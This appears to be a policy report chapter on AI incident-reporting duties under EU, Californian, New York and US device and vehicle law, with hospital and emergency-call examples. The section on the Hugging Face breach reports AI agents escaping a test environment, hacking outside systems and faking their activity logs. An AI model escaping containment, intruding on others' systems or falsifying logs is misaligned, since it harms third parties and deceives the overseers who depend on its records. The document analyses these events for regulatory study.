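The FAA's order protects information that people volunteer, while the NTSB's database does not have to depend on voluntary reports, so the dispute over disclosure is smaller than it looks. AI incident data could be divided the same way. Authorities would publish the affected versions, the corrections and the rates calculated automatically from logs, but keep a nurse's voluntary account of an incident confidential, because it would add little to a public table and its details could identify her.

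However, combined figures protect companies less in AI than in aviation. An average over 41 airlines reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If only two companies sell a certain kind of model to equal numbers of hospitals, and the published average is 6 missed patients per 1,000, a company that knows its own rate is 4 can work out that its rival's is 8. Publishing both rates by name would give neither company new information, but it would let the hospitals see them.

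## What the law requires to be reported

A company that doesn't disclose its failure rates may still have to tell an authority when its AI system injures someone. The authority and the deadline depend mostly on the product. Hospital risk scores, driverless taxis and general-purpose models come under different laws, most of which don't require companies to report near misses.

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The table compares the main AI laws with the rules on medical devices and automated vehicles.

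| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Near misses? | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | No | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | No | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | None required |
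| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |
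| US device rules (in force) | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | Yes for manufacturers, no for hospitals | Manufacturers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | FDA, the manufacturer or both | MAUDE database |
| EU device rules (in force) | Manufacturers | Incident that led or might have led to death or serious harm | Yes | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | National device authority | Safety notices, but generally not the reports |
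| US vehicle order (June 2025 version) | Named manufacturers and operators | Crash with the system active in the last 30 seconds | No | 5 days if serious, monthly for lesser driverless crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Public data with some details withheld |

The American state laws cover few of the companies that sell AI to hospitals or railways. California's law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company that makes a risk score for ward patients will use far less computing than that, although it may build its product on a model from a developer the law covers.

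### Devices and vehicles

The device rules are the only ones in the table that clearly cover near misses. A manufacturer in the US must report a malfunction that would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the deterioration model counts as a device, its maker would therefore probably have to report the nurse's near miss, but only if the hospital had told the maker about it. US hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries, and EU law largely leaves hospitals' reporting duties to the member states.

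The model may not count as a device in the US, where Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice. It may also be hard to call one missed patient a malfunction. A maker that advertises its model as catching 90% of deteriorating patients could argue that any single miss is normal performance. The late-result fault is easier to call a malfunction because the model handles certain data wrongly. The EU definition of a device incident, which the European Commission (2025) cites in its draft guidelines on Article 73, covers a deterioration in performance as well as a malfunction.

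EU device law also covers gradual decline. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must choose the statistical method and the observation period in advance. The cumulative-sum test described earlier requires the same kind of choice, so a provider could use it to meet this duty.

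The US vehicle order covers only crashes, so a manufacturer doesn't have to report that a car braked for a shadow if nothing hit it. If another car runs into it and an airbag inflates, the manufacturer must report the crash within five days. Operators of driverless vehicles must also report less serious crashes monthly, but since June 2025 only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. This threshold should exclude many of the very minor collisions that Waymo reported under earlier versions of the order.

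### The EU duties step by step

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, to report serious incidents. These cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

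Suppose the software ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint. The ambulance arrives late, and the caller survives with lasting heart damage.

1. The provider should already be monitoring the software. Article 72 requires it to plan this monitoring and then to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Some of the data will have to come from deployers.
2. The ambulance service, as deployer, must inform the provider immediately. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this as within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.
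3. The provider looks for a link between the software and the harm. It must report as soon as it has established a link or found one reasonably likely, so it can't wait for proof.
4. If the link remains unclear, the provider must still report within 15 days of the date when it, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread across member states.
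5. The first report may be incomplete, with a full one to follow.
6. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.
7. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It can request documents, evaluate the system and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

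If the ambulance service and the provider both learn of the error on 1 March and the provider reproduces it on 5 March, the provider must report it at once. If the provider can't reproduce the error but a link remains possible, it has until 16 March. If the caller had died, the limit would have been 11 March. Where the time limit runs from when the deployer becomes aware, each day the ambulance service waits before telling the provider leaves the provider one less day to investigate.

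These limits don't help if nobody connects the harm with the software, which can also happen with medical devices. Monitoring under Article 72 could find such cases, for example by comparing low-ranked calls with later hospital diagnoses, but only if hospitals and ambulance services share that data.

Article 73 does not cover every dangerous use of AI. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. For aviation, these include the reporting duties of Regulation 376/2014.

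### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can now fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A transitional period covers models that were on the market before August 2025 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

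Article 73 has little practical effect so far. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 and the rest a year later, according to the European Commission's proposal to change the timetable. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

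Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk appear to be among those postponed. The two articles will therefore probably bind no one until those rules apply, even though they are in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. A model that a hospital installs in 2026 could stay outside Article 73 for years.

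The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, but it is unclear whether it has adopted a final version. Final guidelines would show how the Commission reads Article 73, but the courts could read it differently. Commentary from before the Omnibus, such as Hunton's, gives an outdated start date of August 2026 for the reporting duty.

For now, device law is thus the main source of compulsory reports about AI in European hospitals.

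### One diagnostic model under several laws

One failure can trigger several EU reporting duties, and the AI Act is meant to limit the duplication, as A&O Shearman explains. If a high-risk system is also a medical device, its provider reports injuries under device law. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, then requires additional reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The next table applies this to a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. It assumes that the tool is a medical device in both jurisdictions and that Article 73 has taken effect.

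| Event | EU device rules | AI Act, Article 73 | US device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malfunction hides a bleed and the patient dies | Manufacturer reports within 10 days | No separate report | Manufacturer within 30 days, hospital within 10 working days |
| A radiologist catches the same malfunction in time | Manufacturer reports within 15 days | No separate report | Manufacturer within 30 days |
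| The tool misses more bleeds in one ethnic group | Report if this led or might have led to serious harm | Report if this seriously breaches laws against discrimination | Report if it is a dangerous malfunction |

The AI Act does not address near misses. The middle row shows that this omission matters less for this tool than it first appears. It matters more for the emergency-call software if that software isn't a medical device, because then no device rule would cover near misses either.

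Other laws may apply to the same tool. If hackers steal patients' scans, European data-protection law generally gives the hospital 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. Since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability. That Act excludes medical devices. If the tool relies on another company's general-purpose model, that company may also have to report incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act. The model's developer would then report to the AI Office while the toolmaker reported to the device authority, and it isn't clear who would combine the two reports.

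### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was injured, so the case is a good test of laws that define incidents by the harm they cause.

California did not require a report of the breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

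Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach a similar but more tentative conclusion. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it has further conditions:

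- The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably qualifies, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their willingness to deceive.
- It must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited damage and hurt no one.

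When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation, published after Snow testified, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the deception easier to establish but does not resolve the question of catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to judge whether an incident was deceptive or showed increased danger, so these judgments shouldn't decide whether the company has to send one. The same problem could arise in a safety-critical setting. If agents entered a hospital's network and someone stopped them before they affected any patient, the three harm-based categories would not apply, and the developer would again have to decide whether its own model had been deceptive enough to report.

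EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the EU of its cyber incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said they had heard from OpenAI before the incident became public.

If OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, as it has said, then it told the Commission within five days, since its own announcement came on 21 July. Five days is the limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The reporting deadline can therefore shift by weeks depending on how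 much a company must know before it is "aware" of an incident.

OpenAI notified the Commission, but that does not prove it had to. The Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

The opposing argument is that the Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on sale. Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the agents also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Article 55 would cover if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market. The exemption for research and testing also does not cover tests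 in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites a Commission official who believes the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

The Commission hasn't settled the question. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By mid-October, the Commission had not announced a finding that either company had broken the law.

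Two less serious incidents show how much companies and outsiders can disagree about the threshold. Independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal incident report. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of a German-language website, but according to The Next Web, the Commission said it had. OpenAI may have filed that report after Euractiv's article appeared.

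Outsiders discovered the website takeover too. Until then, a stricter reporting threshold would have made no difference, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

### Gaps in the EU rules

Article 73 leaves out near misses, which is its critics' most common objection, but other parts of the Act partly fill the gap. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system poses an unacceptable risk to health or safety must immediately investigate and inform the authority, even if nobody has been hurt. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to suspect such a risk must also inform the authority and suspend use of the system. A provider that discovered the late-result fault in a system covered by these articles would probably have to report it. A single unexplained near miss would probably not have to be reported, even though such near misses often lead to the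 discovery of a fault. The duties in both articles have also been postponed.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single event. They give the example of pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement between sellers. They also describe how false data fed to connected AI systems in a power grid could cause a chain of outages.

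A similar failure could happen with emergency calls if one company's software drops the word "chest" from "chest pain" when transcribing a call, and another company's software then ranks the call as minor. The transcription error is small, and the ranking is reasonable for the text the second system received. Each provider could conclude that the other was responsible, and neither might report. The Act handles this better than the draft guidelines because it covers harm that a system causes indirectly, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The guidelines could tell both providers to report.

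Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a structured way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected infringement, but a nurse who sees a model fail usually can't tell whether anyone has broken the law. California is more open, since members of the public can report possible critical safety incidents to the same office that companies report to, according to the Governor of California (2025).

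GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU also has no rule requiring developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident. A provider could report a fault and correct its own product, while a competitor discovers the same fault only after another injury.

### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made seven recommendations in that brief on 18 September 2026:

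1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and companies' internal use of models.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan corrections, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

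GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers, but most would suit the hospital too. The last proposal is probably the most valuable, because if a report leads to no correction, every other hospital still has the same fault. The fourth matters less, because a hospital normally knows whose risk score it bought. By contrast, Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack when it announced the breach.

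Arnold and Llerena would change what companies report as well as the threshold for reporting. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want reports to show how a company detected the incident, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. Companies would have to report the most severe incidents immediately. They could report others periodically, or send a short notice first and the details once the danger had passed.

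They also warn against giving companies a reason not to look for risks. If a company has to report whatever its risk assessments reveal but can decide how thorough to make them, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. The same would apply to a hospital provider that had to report declines in accuracy but could choose how often to measure it. A wider reporting duty therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, which Article 72 could provide for high-risk systems.

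OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53. Its proposal, described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but not a model that gives patients wrong scores. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require incident reports from developers of advanced AI.

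### The case against wider duties

Authorities may be unable to read every report they receive. The EU unit that supervises general-purpose models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web. If 300 hospitals each reported two near misses a month with the same deterioration model, the authority would receive 7,200 reports a year. Reviewing this one product's reports at two hours each would take 14,400 hours, or the full-time work of about nine people. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into effect, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the choices California has to make early on.

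The FDA lets medical device manufacturers report many kinds of malfunction in quarterly summaries, and EU law allows periodic summaries of similar device incidents once their cause is known. An AI provider could likewise send one monthly count of near misses for each model version, with full reports only for serious or unfamiliar ones. The authority would lose some detail but would see a sudden rise more easily in a monthly count than in hundreds of separate forms.

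Compulsory reporting also raises the liability problem discussed earlier in connection with safe harbours. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school and fears that companies will conceal vulnerabilities if they expect disclosure to bring penalties or unwarranted shutdowns. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but a patient's lawyer may still be able to use the facts in it. However, a company that fails to report a serious incident under the AI Act can face fines as well as civil claims, according to Latham & Watkins.

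This is a better argument against punishing companies for what they disclose than against requiring them to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure wasn't how the RubyGems and website incidents became known, and a hospital is even less likely than outside security researchers to discover what a provider knows.

Reports of security incidents can also help the next attacker, and a central collection of them would be an obvious target for hackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's summary, but the exemption doesn't protect them from theft. Developers could leave the technical details out of the first notice and supply them after correcting the flaw. Most near misses in hospitals would not need this precaution, because an attacker gains little from learning that a risk score mishandles late blood results.
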